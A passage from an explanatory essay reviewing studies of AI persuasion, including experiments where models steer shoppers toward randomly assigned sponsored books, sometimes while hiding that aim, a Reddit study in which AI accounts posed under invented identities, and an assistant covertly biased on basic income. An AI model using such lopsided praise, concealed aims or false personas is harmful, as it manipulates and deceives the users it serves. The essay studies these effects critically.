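If asking and planning account for most of a model's success in getting people to act, the number of signatures it collects is weak evidence of the quality of its arguments. A campaign that trained a model to collect more signatures might make it better at securing pledges without improving its arguments. However, the participants were paid to take part, and the actions required little of them. Reasons may matter more when an action is more demanding.

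### Choosing a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether models could steer purchases. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The model promoted sponsored books, a fifth of the catalog that the software picked at random for each shopper. These books were therefore, on average, no better than the rest and no better suited to the shopper.

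Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others chatted with one of five models, which either listed sponsored books first in neutral language or actively promoted them. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards. It is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

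| Format | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model promotes them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, but model hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the model openly promoted sponsored books, shoppers were about six times as likely to choose a given sponsored book as a given unsponsored one, if one in five of the books on offer was sponsored. Only 22 percent of those shoppers noticed any bias. The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

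The models rarely made up facts about the books. Their descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives, ran an average of 67 words longer, and linked the books to the shopper's tastes. They described the other books flatly or added warnings. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model warned about the alternatives or described them briefly. The models chose their own tactics, so these are correlations.

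This is close to paltering. A shopper could check every statement about a recommended thriller and still not learn that the model would have praised a different book just as warmly if that book had been picked at random. The flaw is in the comparison between the books, and the shopper sees only the model's side of it.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the models created real conviction, because shoppers who had heard a sales pitch were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But between 61 and 70 percent of each group took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. Most shoppers apparently did not care much about their choice, and people may be easier to steer when they have little at stake. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percent more of the shoppers who had heard a pitch gave up their book.

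### Persuasive techniques in ordinary answers

A model can influence people without being told to. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra looked for persuasive techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations. They turned Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions for five models. They used a separate prompt to generate the user's side of each conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the models' replies for 40 techniques.

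All but three of the 7,657 replies checked contained at least one persuasion technique. The list of techniques included encouragement and compliments, which are normal in a helpful conversation, so the high rate is not necessarily alarming. Appeals to logic appeared in 69 percent of replies, and framing, which means presenting a matter in a particular light, appeared in 34 percent. In conversations about mental health, the models relied more on emotional support, and 53 percent of their replies contained encouragement.

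The researchers also checked 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 23 percent of these appealed to logic, and people relied more on negative emotions and personal stories. Models also cited evidence 11 percentage points more often than people did.

When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77 percent of replies and the use of framing rose by 18 percentage points. Invitations to reflect on the question fell by almost 18 points, to about 4 percent. At least in these simulations, models told to persuade apparently leave users less room to think the question over.

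These figures measure what kinds of reasons models give, not how good the reasons are. The Hill Road reply, for example, would count as evidence-based persuasion. The audit also had no real users, so it could not measure whether any technique changed anyone's mind.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to persuade real users of the Reddit forum Change My View. Their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success in "deltas", which users award to a commenter who has changed or seriously challenged their view.

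The users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were talking to AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university said it would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

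Any success the accounts had is therefore weak evidence. Other researchers have no published study to examine, and a reader who gives a delta to an account posing as an assault survivor may be responding to false testimony. Comparisons with human commenters are also difficult, because people choose which posts to answer and may pick harder or easier ones than the bots did.

Observing real conversations can reveal things that experiments with assigned topics cannot, such as how often people ask about politics and whether a model offers evidence without being asked. But people who raise a subject may already be reconsidering it, so a change of mind after a conversation may have another cause, a problem that random assignment solves. Judging the arguments also requires a measure of quality that, unlike a delta, does not depend on whether the user was convinced.

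### Models with no instruction to persuade

People increasingly turn to AI for political information, according to a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, summarized in LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026). Randomized experiments suggest that such use can change opinions even when the model has not been instructed to persuade. In the voice conversations reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), for example, people's opinions shifted compared with a control group, and the shift was larger among those who had initially disagreed with the model.

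A language model can shift opinions through its choice of facts. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI summaries of historical events subtly shifted people's opinions, even when the summaries were accurate and the questions neutral. A summary must omit some facts, and readers cannot easily tell whether the selection favors one side.

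People also appear to learn from such conversations. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people in the United Kingdom to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups learned a similar amount. When nobody tells the model to argue for a side, its answers may therefore inform people about as well as their own searches do.

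*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as an outside standard for assessing how conversations with language models change people's opinions. In a deliberative poll, a group of citizens answers questions about an issue, reads balanced information, discusses the issue and then answers the same questions again. The researchers compared opinion changes in earlier polls with those in 4,088 conversations between people and models about American politics and AI policy. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, including within groups defined by party or initial opinion.

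This match is encouraging because participants in the deliberative polls had heard more than one side. If the models had argued for randomly chosen sides, their effects would have tended to cancel out, and there would have been no match. But poll participants can be wrong, and the match does not show that the models gave good reasons in any particular conversation.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

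For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a randomized experiment that came close to everyday use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

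Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference, since only 60 percent of the people with the biased assistant ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even if the whole effect came from those people, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The assistant mentioned the policy in passing, while the open conversation allowed time to develop a case and answer objections. We would expect this result if people need substantial reasons to change their minds, but people in the open conversation also gave it their full attention and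 reported their opinions right afterward.

A smaller test in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of which reasons the assistant presents. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It gave a random half a balanced account of the benefits and harms, and gave the rest a more positive account. The group given the positive account ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media than the other group, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.
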